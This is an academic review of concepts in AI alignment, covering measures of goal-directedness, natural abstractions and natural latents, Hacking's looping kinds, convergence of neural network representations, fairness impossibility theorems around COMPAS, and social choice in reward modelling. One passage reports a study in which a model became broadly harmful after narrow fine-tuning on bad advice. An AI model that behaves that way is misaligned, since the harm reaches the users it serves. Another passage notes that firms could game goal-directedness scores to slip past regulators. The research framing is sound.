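A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. If researchers don't know the goal, they can choose some variables, try every utility function over them and take the highest score.

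The measure does well on Carnap's criteria of exactness and fruitfulness. MacDermott and colleagues prove, for example, that if an agent's decisions are connected to a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent must score at least as high for that state as for the outcome. Researchers can therefore look for evidence of a long-term goal before the outcome occurs.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives several counterexamples, most of them meant to show that the measure differs from the everyday concept of goal-directedness.

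If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese behaves the same as one wandering about. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that any agent would count as directed towards whatever lies outside its influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure gives zero in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours tie. That is true, but a tie is reasonable when the behaviour provides no evidence either way. This is a technical problem, which researchers can fix by putting some cheese in the grid and trying again.

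In another version of the example, the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard also treat this as a technical problem, but it is harder to dismiss. If the only variable is whether the mouse ends up in the hole, the score is zero. If researchers also record the route, a mouse that always goes left can score 0.69 for "entering from the left". The score changes only because the researchers chose different variables, since the mouse behaves the same way in both cases.

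The same behaviour can fit goals described at different levels of granularity. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food. If there is no other food, all three goals predict its behaviour equally well. Researchers can separate some of them by adding bread, but they can always think of a finer distinction. MacDermott and colleagues found a version of this problem in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, an agent that pursued it perfectly headed for the nearest goal squares, so it also scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching only those.

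Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, each watching the other. If one moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each decision depends on the other, so the diagram contains a loop, which the single-agent method does not allow. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This difficulty does not by itself make goals depend on the observer, since a quantity can be well defined but impractical to compute. Researchers can treat the second mouse as part of the environment if it follows a fixed rule, but not if it adapts to the first.

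Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify the task from a network's raw weights. It did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks can pursue the same goal in too many different ways for such a program to recognize it. The evidence is fairly weak, because the information may have been present in a form that the program couldn't detect. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera had earlier examined networks' internal activity instead of their weights.

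Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score only describes how well a chosen model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this, saying that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables and should be read as measuring the evidence those variables provide about goal-directedness. Any agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards producing its own text. The score also depends on the situations in which researchers observe the agent. Two nearly identical agents can get very different scores if a single different choice at the start leads them into different surroundings.

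The black hole and granularity examples give good reason to think that goal-directedness is relative to a description, but this relativity doesn't make the term contested in Gallie's sense. Speed is relative too, and people can agree that a train passenger is still relative to the carriage and moving relative to the ground without settling a dispute about values. Likewise, two researchers who choose the same variables and observe the same behaviour in the same environment will calculate the same score. "Goal-directed" also isn't a term of praise, as a contested term in Gallie's sense would be.

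That could change if the score had consequences. MacDermott and colleagues hope that measures like theirs will help with AI governance, and warn that a score can be misleadingly low if nobody measures the variable the system is pursuing. If a regulator restricted systems that scored above a threshold, companies would have a reason to choose variables that kept their scores low, and people affected by those systems would have a reason to object to the choice.

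## Natural abstractions and socially made concepts

The mouse's score for goal-directedness changed when researchers recorded its route, even though its behaviour stayed the same. They could justify choosing one set of variables over another if the structure of the world favoured some concepts. John Wentworth thinks it does. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he proposed that this structure would lead many different learners to roughly the same concepts, called *natural abstractions*. If "agent" is one, as researchers like Alex Altair hope, a definition of it can be right or wrong, but if people made the concept for their own purposes, any definition has to be judged by those purposes.

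### Five claims in one hypothesis

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a detailed critique of Wentworth's work, and began by separating claims that readers tended to run together. The main ones are:

1. The physical world abstracts well. The information about a system that matters far away from it is much smaller than a full description of the system.
2. A wide variety of learners, including AI systems, use roughly the same summaries.
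3. People's everyday concepts are among those summaries.
4. The summaries are well separated, so someone who points roughly at one has picked it out.
5. Natural abstractions consist of information that a learner could recover from many separate parts of a system.

A spinning gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but an engineer across the room needs to know little more than its speed and perhaps its temperature. The engineer could work out how fast the whole gear is turning from any small patch of it, but could learn almost nothing about atoms on the far side from the motion of one atom.

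The claim about separation is less obvious. A learner could track the product of speed and temperature, speed squared times temperature, or any of endless slightly different mixtures. As evidence that people don't think this way, Wentworth points out that one person can learn what another means by "snow" from a few examples. A few examples would not be enough to pick out one concept from endless near-identical candidates.

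It is unclear what would refute the claim about learners. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical post, starts from a summary of the hypothesis in which "a wide variety of cognitive systems" should converge on the same concepts. If two systems turn out to use different concepts, a defender can always reply that the claim was never meant to cover both. The hypothesis needs to be stated more precisely, which Wentworth has spent years trying to do.

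### Natural latents

A *latent variable* is something a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and call a latent Λ *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). The parts are independent given Λ, so someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁.
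- **Redundancy:** H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0. Either part alone leaves almost no uncertainty about Λ.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses Wentworth's standard example, a biased die rolled 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. If the chance of a six is 25 percent, the first batch will contain about 250 sixes, and anyone who sees it will expect about 250 in the second. But someone who already knew the die's exact bias would not change their prediction after seeing the first batch, so the bias satisfies mediation.

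It also comes close to satisfying redundancy, because either batch gives a good estimate. The typical error in the estimated chance of a six is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1000) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. The rolls have to be in batches for this to work, since a single roll reveals very little about the bias.

"Close to" involves a compromise between mediation and redundancy. Nobody can recover the bias to ten decimal places from 1,000 rolls, so redundancy requires a rounded version. If we round to the nearest five percentage points, both batches will usually give 25 percent. But the first batch still helps to predict the second, because it shows where the true chance probably lies between 22.5 and 27.5 percent. Finer rounding improves mediation but weakens redundancy. Two learners can therefore expect to share the concept of the bias "to reasonable precision", where the number of rolls determines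 what is reasonable.

Temperature works in much the same way. Any moderately large chunk of gas in a sealed container gives nearly the same reading, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the motion in one chunk from the detailed motion in a distant one.

Many related things have no natural latent. The heights of two sisters are correlated because the sisters share genes and a childhood. That shared background may explain the whole correlation, which would satisfy mediation, but nobody could work it out from one sister's height, so it fails redundancy. In the exact case, a natural latent exists only if each part alone determines some shared quantity and the parts are independent given that quantity.

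### What the translation theorem guarantees

Suppose Alice and Bob have each built a model of the same environment. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers. They assume that:

- Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the observations into X₁ and X₂.
- They make the same predictions about both parts.
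- Each of them has a latent that fully explains the connection between the parts, which is the mediation condition.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

The proof in one direction is short. Bob's latent explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so all the information they share must pass through it. Alice's latent can be worked out from either part alone, so it consists of shared information. Bob's latent must therefore contain Alice's.

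For the other direction, the assumptions allow Bob to memorize the first batch of rolls and use the list as his latent, since X₁ trivially explains everything it has in common with X₂. He could also memorize the second batch. If Alice's concept must be a function of whatever latent Bob chooses, it must be redundant, meaning recoverable from either batch alone.

The result also tolerates small errors in the two conditions. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two answers usually match, but they can differ if the coin is nearly fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the first. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

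The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories could make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal concepts. Wentworth and Lorell have found conditions under which that can't happen, at least for one of the concepts involved. If two agents both use natural latents, each can work out the other's.

Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect that learners will use natural latents, but the theorem does not show this. A natural latent is the smallest thing that explains a connection, so a learner with limited memory has reason to prefer it, and a learner that can't rely on any single input has reason to track information that appears in several places. Their worked examples are coins, dice and gases. Deconfusion researchers would need a similar result for "agent" or "goal", and they would have to say what the two parts are.

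### The 2023 critique and later work

Chan, Lang and Jenner thought abstraction was an important subject but that Wentworth had overstated how much of the theory was finished. They objected, among other things, that several of the central arguments were only sketches and that the earlier theorems described an infinite limit. A gear's speed, for example, matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. Those two objections no longer apply, because *Natural Latents* has full proofs with explicit error bounds for finite cases.

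A more fundamental objection is that the theorems cover what information is present but not the computation needed to extract it. An AI system's internal state might determine the value of a human concept without anyone being able to compute that value in time to use it, as with an encrypted message. Wentworth immediately agreed with this objection. The later theorem has the same limitation, because it guarantees only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists.

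Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed out that redundancy depends on how someone describes the system. Suppose two particles are either both on the left of a line or both on the right. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But a physicist might describe the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives learners a strong reason to divide the world into nearby regions. The critics answered that centres of mass are also perfectly reasonable to use. *Natural Latents* handles the problem by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on the division. This seems fair for dice but more questionable for "goal", given how much the mouse's score depended on the choice of variables.

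Wentworth identified another weakness himself. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, which two real learners never will. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is nearly certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is nearly certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each allows a chance of 1 in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, that the other is right. By the theory's usual measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits. But Alice's natural latent is the entire message and Bob's is empty, so their concepts differ by a million bits.

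Wentworth later found a way to choose latents that limits this kind of mismatch, but he called the bound mediocre, and it gets worse as the number of variables grows. A commenter questioned whether such mismatches are a problem, since one short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Perhaps a good theory of concepts should allow small amounts of evidence to have drastic effects. If so, similar training may not be enough to ensure similar concepts.

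One of the theory's proofs has also failed and had to be replaced. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced that whenever a natural latent containing random noise exists, a noise-free one of similar quality exists too. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof, and an update to the online version of *Natural Latents* calls it fatal. A year later Lorell obtained a new proof with the help of language models and had a computer check it. The new proof shows that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771. Others soon reduced this factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is near 2. Under the original bound, an error of 0.01 bits could become almost 18 bits, enough to make the guarantee worthless for most purposes, whereas the improved bound keeps it below one bit.

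The critics' complaint about experiments is still partly justified. Wentworth always described the hypothesis as a claim about the world that needed testing, but most of the relevant tests have come from researchers who were studying neural networks for other reasons.

### Classifications that change people

People often react to the categories others put them in, whereas a die is unaffected by what anyone believes about its bias. The philosopher Ian Hacking studied this subject for decades and wrote a book on the 1980s epidemic of multiple personality. As more doctors made the diagnosis, more unhappy people showed the symptoms, and patients who would once have had two or three personalities came to have more than a dozen. Doctors then revised their idea of the disorder to fit the new patients. Hacking (2006), in *Kinds of People*, calls this the *looping effect*. People change in response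 to being classified, so the classification no longer fits them and has to change too. He also thought that the sciences sometimes "make up people" by creating kinds of person that in a certain sense did not exist before.

Looping can violate both conditions on a natural latent. Suppose a casino publishes the results of the first 1,000 rolls, and a player responds by filing the die until sixes are rarer. Sixes make up 25 percent of the first batch and 17 percent of the second. Redundancy fails because neither batch reveals a bias that they share. Mediation also fails, because how much the player files off depends on the published count, including whatever part of it was luck. The first batch would therefore help predict the second even for someone who knew the die's original bias.

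A learner can repair mediation by including the published count in the latent. But this worsens redundancy, because the learner usually can't recover that count from the second batch alone. A more abstract concept may work better. If players in hundreds of casinos respond to published results in the same way, "how players respond to published results" could itself be a natural latent, though "the bias of this die" is not. None of this contradicts the theorem, which doesn't imply that every useful concept meets its conditions.

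According to *Much Ado About Things* (2021), a conference paper on Hacking's work, he drew the stronger conclusion that kinds created by looping are inherently unstable and so can't be the basis of any science of society. This goes too far, because feedback can also stabilize a category. Suppose a court labels a defendant high-risk and jails him before trial. He loses his job and his flat, which makes him more likely to offend after his release. If he does, his record will match the label. Laimann (2020) raises this problem against Hacking's account in *Capricious Kinds*. She argues that such kinds are troublesome because the mechanisms behind their stability and change are systematically hard to understand and predict.

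The example of the defendant should also worry proponents of natural abstractions. The label "high-risk" may have begun as a crude guess, but once judges, employers and landlords all act on it, it predicts much about a person's life, and an observer could recover it from several separate records. In a discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a commenter suggested that an unnatural concept can become natural in this way if sufficiently influential agents use it, and Wentworth agreed. So a concept can pass the test because powerful people imposed it, and passing does not show that they were right to do so.

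The same commenter thought "tree" was a much better candidate for a natural abstraction than "justice", because ideas of justice depend heavily on social instincts that evolved through a long series of accidents. Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that "human values" is one.

### Concepts chosen for a purpose

Some concepts change because people decide to change them. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes made this rule unworkable, so the law changed and owners could no longer forbid flights overhead. The change came about because people wanted air travel while keeping most of what made owning land valuable, not because anyone had discovered a fact about the sky that earlier lawyers had missed.

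The philosopher Sally Haslanger recommends doing this deliberately. In a 2000 paper on gender and race, she proposed that we ask what we want a concept for and then adopt the definition that best serves that purpose. Her purpose was to fight injustice, so she defined a woman, roughly, as someone whom society subordinates because of observed or imagined bodily features that people take as evidence of a female role in reproduction. On this definition, a female person whom nobody subordinates is not a woman. Haslanger accepted that consequence because she wanted the concept to pick out an injustice that people should end.

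Carnap also judged definitions by their usefulness, but the uses he had in mind were mostly scientific. Haslanger's are moral and political, and people who reject her aims have no reason to accept her definition. Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics can help with part of the disagreement, because researchers could use it to check whether the pattern Haslanger describes shows up independently in, say, records of pay and records of violence. If it does, the pattern is something real that a word could refer to, but the people who use the word "woman" would still have to decide whether it should refer to that pattern.

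People contest fairness in a similar way, and it raises the same problem. A natural latent over court records might capture how harshly judges treat a group. An auditor would find that useful, but could not learn from it how harshly judges ought to treat anyone.

### Do neural networks converge?

A neural network converts each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its *representation*. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design, data, or whether they work with images or text. Wentworth and Lorell cite the work of Huh and colleagues as evidence that concepts converge.

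The evidence has become weaker since then. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making a network deeper or wider can inflate its similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data, which show how much similarity to expect by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations then disappeared, but agreement on which items are neighbours remained, even between image and text models. For example, dog and fox may be the nearest neighbours of wolf in two networks, but at different distances in each.

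This supports a modest version of natural abstraction. If learners agree about which things belong together, they can probably learn each other's words for "dog" and "tree". A definition that depends on degrees, such as one of how harmful an action is, also requires agreement about how far apart things are, and the networks differ on that.

Even the modest version depends on the choice of measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only when researchers measure similarity by counting shared neighbours. It also notes that there is no consensus on what the models are supposed to converge to.

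Similar representations may have different content. Philosophers call one version of this the *disjunction problem*. A detector that responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights, could represent horses or it could represent horses-or-cows-in-the-dark. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation can't determine which, so researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared concept. For example, two networks could group pictures of cows together because both recognize cows, or because both recognize grass. Researchers can separate these possibilities by showing the networks a cow on a beach, which is the kind of active test the paper recommends.

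Convergence can also come from the way people train networks. Ziyin and Chuang studied deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyze completely. They proved that two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data by the standard method, will end up with the same representation in every layer, apart from a rotation. Most of the equally good solutions don't have this property, but training never reaches them. The proof also suggests at least six ways the convergence can break down. Engineers train nearly all large networks by some variant of this method, so the agreement among those networks may partly result from the method, and a learner built on other principles might not form the same representations.

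For alignment, the most relevant question is whether models share representations of traits such as harmfulness. Researchers often look for a *direction*, a pattern of internal activity that gets stronger as the trait does, then add or remove it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found such a direction in a model that had become broadly harmful after narrow training on bad advice. Removing the same direction reduced harmful behaviour in versions trained on different data. However, all the versions started from the same original model, which may already have had the direction.

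Oozeer and colleagues went further in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). They trained a mapping from one model's internal activity to another's, then used it to carry over a direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The transfer worked across several pairs of models. This is close to the kind of translation Wentworth and Lorell have in mind, and it deals with the worry about computation, since the researchers computed the mapping.

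### Shared training text

These models all learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which makes their agreement much harder to interpret. For example, every large language model has a concept of the constellation Orion because people have written about it so often. But Orion's stars lie at very different distances from Earth, and other cultures have grouped them in other ways. A researcher who compared the models would find strong agreement about a group that exists only because people on Earth grouped those stars together.

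Images don't entirely avoid the problem. Another commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* noted that a model that has to predict English captions will learn the concepts of English speakers, and even uncaptioned pictures reflect people's choices about what to photograph. Still, agreement between a language model and a model trained only on uncaptioned pictures is better evidence than agreement between two language models, because the picture model was not trained on the language model's text.

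The evidence is damaged more for some concepts than for others. Trees shape what people write about them, and a robot that had never read anything would still encounter trees, so we can check whether learners without text form a similar concept. For "harmful", it is hard to say what data would allow the same check. A learner could observe injuries and deaths without human commentary, but people also call insults, lies and breaches of privacy harmful. To learn which ones count, it would have to learn what people think.

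A better test would compare models trained on writings from societies that had little contact with each other. If their directions for harm matched, shared human instincts or common features of social life might explain it, and either explanation would be more interesting than overlapping training data. The models might also all classify killing as harmful but differ on blasphemy, which would help researchers see which parts of the concept depend on a particular society.

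An engineer may not care why models agree on a concept. If every model has learned roughly what English speakers mean by "harmful", developers can use the word in instructions and expect models to interpret it that way, whether or not it names a natural abstraction. But they will be relying on a custom, and the people whose writing the models learned it from did not agree on the hard cases.

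## What impossibility theorems show

When people define a word like "fair" or "harmful" in different ways, an impossibility theorem can prove that no system satisfies all the definitions at once. This may reflect a real conflict between things people want, or only a fault in how someone wrote the definitions. Researchers have argued about which it is since 2016, when the dispute over COMPAS prompted two such theorems about risk scores.

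### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire about matters such as past arrests, housing and crime among friends. It does not ask about race. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. It counts a new arrest as reoffending and any score above 4 as "higher risk":

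| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders with a low-risk label | 28% | 48% |
| People with a higher-risk label who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely to have a higher-risk label. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, rejected the charge of racial bias because people with the same label reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

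### The two theorems

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two comparisons are connected. The argument uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p, the *base rate*, is the share of people who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags as high-risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
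- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. For each of these correct flags there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, with reoffending rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 350 of them. Since only 60 percent of its flags are correct, it also flags about 233 of the 500 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 0.47. In the second group, it flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 140 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of 0.20. When reoffending rates differ and PPV is equal,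 the false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups unless every flag is correct or the score flags no reoffenders.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

1. **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 30 percent of the people with a score of 30 percent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
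2. **Balance for the positive class:** reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
3. **Balance for the negative class:** non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. To see why, let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which means that

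y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

It is easy to misstate what these theorems rule out. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that a score can be calibrated in each group and still have equal error rates. Here is an example with 120 people in each group:

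| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 60 people at 80%, of whom 48 reoffend | 48 people at 67%, of whom 32 reoffend |
| Low scores | 60 people at 20%, of whom 12 reoffend | 72 people at 11%, of whom 8 reoffend |

If a court flags everyone above 50 percent, both error rates are 20 percent in both groups. The score fails the other tests, because flagged people have an 80 percent risk in one group and a 67 percent risk in the other, and reoffenders' average scores also differ between the groups. The claim that "calibration and equal error rates are incompatible" therefore omits a condition that the proof needs.

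### A choice of values

On one reading, the theorems ended a confused argument. Each side in the COMPAS dispute treated its own measure as the test of bias, and a court could hope for a better tool that passed both. After the theorems, anyone choosing a tool had to decide which kind of equality mattered more. Selbst and colleagues say this choice can't be made mathematically. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their result applies equally to human estimates of risk, so replacing the software with a judge would not avoid the choice.

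The theorems require some imbalance in COMPAS's error rates but don't fix its size, so they don't excuse all of it. Suppose COMPAS had missed 28 percent of white reoffenders, as it did with Black reoffenders, and its flags had been as accurate as before. By Chouldechova's formula, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 32 percent, and the gap between the groups would have been 13 points instead of 21. The other 8 points reflect COMPAS's higher miss rate for white reoffenders, which neither theorem required.

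The theorems also take the base rates as given. ProPublica measured arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the conflict comes from the data.

### Are the criteria requirements of fairness?

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of the conflicting criteria are not requirements of fairness, so their incompatibility need not trouble us. He imagines giving people coins at random and randomly assigning each person to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its chance of landing heads. A predictor uses that number as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

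In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, half the people in each room get heads, yet the results differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

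The predictor ignores the rooms and uses the best information available, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to fair. Yet of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden lists, it satisfies only calibration within groups. Since base rates are equal, a predictor could meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions by scoring everybody 0.5, but it would have to ignore the labels.

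This is a good counterexample to the claim that every fair predictor must have equal error rates. Hedden accepts that unequal rates may be evidence of unfairness, and that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. He thinks the remedy for such harms is often to change something other than the predictor, such as the threshold for denying bail or the social conditions behind the scores.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden written with three colleagues. They argue that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. A room has no effect on a coin, but race can affect where people live, whether employers hire them and how often police stop them. Hedden acknowledges this difference but answers that one counterexample is enough to show a criterion isn't necessary for fairness. He is right about predictors in general, but equal error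 rates may still matter in a particular setting, such as a court whose data reflect past discrimination.

Calibration can also conflict with the common view that fairness requires ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 10 percent chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30 percent chance. A calibrated predictor then has to use the room, which here represents a person's group. People also belong to several groups at once. ProPublica found that 61.2 percent of men whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women, so the label meant roughly the same thing across races but not across sexes.

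### How much a small tolerance helps

In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues kept the criteria but stopped requiring exact equality. They rounded each rate to a whole percentage and counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that two groups could have, over a wide range of base rates. They found 3,640 combinations with exact equality and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained even when base rates differed by almost 20 points.

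This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved that a score can nearly satisfy their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Bell and colleagues add that "nearly" can include differences common in practice.

COMPAS is a case in point, since its base rates are 12 points apart. Chouldechova's formula allows the following combination, in which every gap is within 5 points:

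| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 29% | 24% |

Such a score would miss half of Black reoffenders, compared with 28 percent for COMPAS. With the tolerance, the strict impossibility becomes a question of how many missed reoffenders a court will accept for more equal treatment. Five points is also a meaningful difference, equal to about 90 of the 1,795 Black defendants in ProPublica's data who did not reoffend.

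Bell and colleagues also tested five real datasets, including school exams in Ukraine and bank loans in Taiwan. For 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and group, they found a selection of people that met all three criteria within their tolerance. One of the three failures involved Ukraine's German exam, where the base rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban ones. But their search used the actual outcomes, which aren't available when a real prediction is made. It showed that acceptable selections exist, but not whether anyone could make them in advance.

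*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) replaces calibration with a weaker criterion called Spanning, which is compatible with equal error rates even when base rates differ.

### Weakening the assumption that carries the proof

These replies suggest reading any impossibility theorem by identifying the assumption the proof depends on, weakening it, and checking whether the conflict remains. Thornley did this with the shutdown theorems by dropping completeness. Anyone can escape a theorem by denying one of its premises, so the weaker assumption must still give people most of what they wanted. People lose little by giving up exactly equal error rates, because nobody needed the rates to match to the tenth decimal place. A defendant who cares about wrongful detention loses much more if the court gives up equal error rates altogether.

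Turing's result holds up well under this treatment, since no rival definition of computation escapes it. The theorems about alignment are more varied.

### Ranking outcomes and combining preferences

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. The argument relies on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, works roughly like this:

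1. Start with 1,000 very happy people, each with a welfare of 100.
2. Raise them to 101 and add a million people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1. This seems no worse, since the original people gain and the new ones have lives worth living.
3. Put all 1,001,000 people at 2. This seems at least as good, because it removes a huge inequality and nearly everyone gains.
4. Raise everyone to 3, which is clearly better.

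The final population is therefore better than the first. But many people believe that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. No ranking of populations is consistent with all these judgments.

The proof assumes that for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good. Eckersley instead lets some comparisons have no definite answer. At least two steps in the circle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would settle it. Learning values from people does not avoid the problem if the system still ends up with a single ranking.

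The conflict remains as indecision when a system faces two options it can't compare. The system could wait, ask a person or choose at random, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal. The theorem seems to reflect a real tension in people's moral views, although it matters most for decisions that affect who will exist.

Developers face a different problem when they combine feedback from many people. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains that the standard way to train a reward model ranks answers in the same order as the *Borda count*, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others. Suppose three people prefer X to Y to Z, and two prefer Y to Z to X. X beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it averages 60 percent of the vote. Y loses to X but beats Z unanimously, so it averages 70 percent. The Borda count therefore ranks Y first,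 even though a majority prefers X to either alternative.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the conditions under which feedback methods break rules like majority preference. Some of these failures are specific to one method, so researchers can reduce them by choosing another. For example, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a training algorithm that less often contradicts unanimous or majority preferences. Whether that is better depends on the case. In the example above, Y might be the better compromise because nobody ranked it last.

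Other failures are harder to avoid. If one person prefers X to Y to Z, another Y to Z to X, and a third Z to X to Y, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No ranking can agree with all three majorities. Kenneth Arrow's theorem extends the difficulty to every voting method that meets a few reasonable conditions. Eckersley thinks AI systems may escape the theorem because the theorem assumes that we can't compare the strength of different people's preferences. But annotators who only choose the better of two answers don't report how strongly they feel. Another way to escape it is to give up the single ranking. Nash learning from human feedback corresponds to a voting rule that can choose among answers at random, which at least treats X, Y and Z equally.

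### Inferring preferences and reaching agreement

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A gambler who keeps losing might enjoy the thrill, or might want money and misjudge the odds. In principle, the gambler might even want to stay at home and always choose whatever least serves that goal. Each explanation combines a goal with a way of pursuing it, and all of them can fit the same behaviour exactly. More observation can't separate them, because each goal can always be paired with a form of irrationality that fits the new behaviour too.

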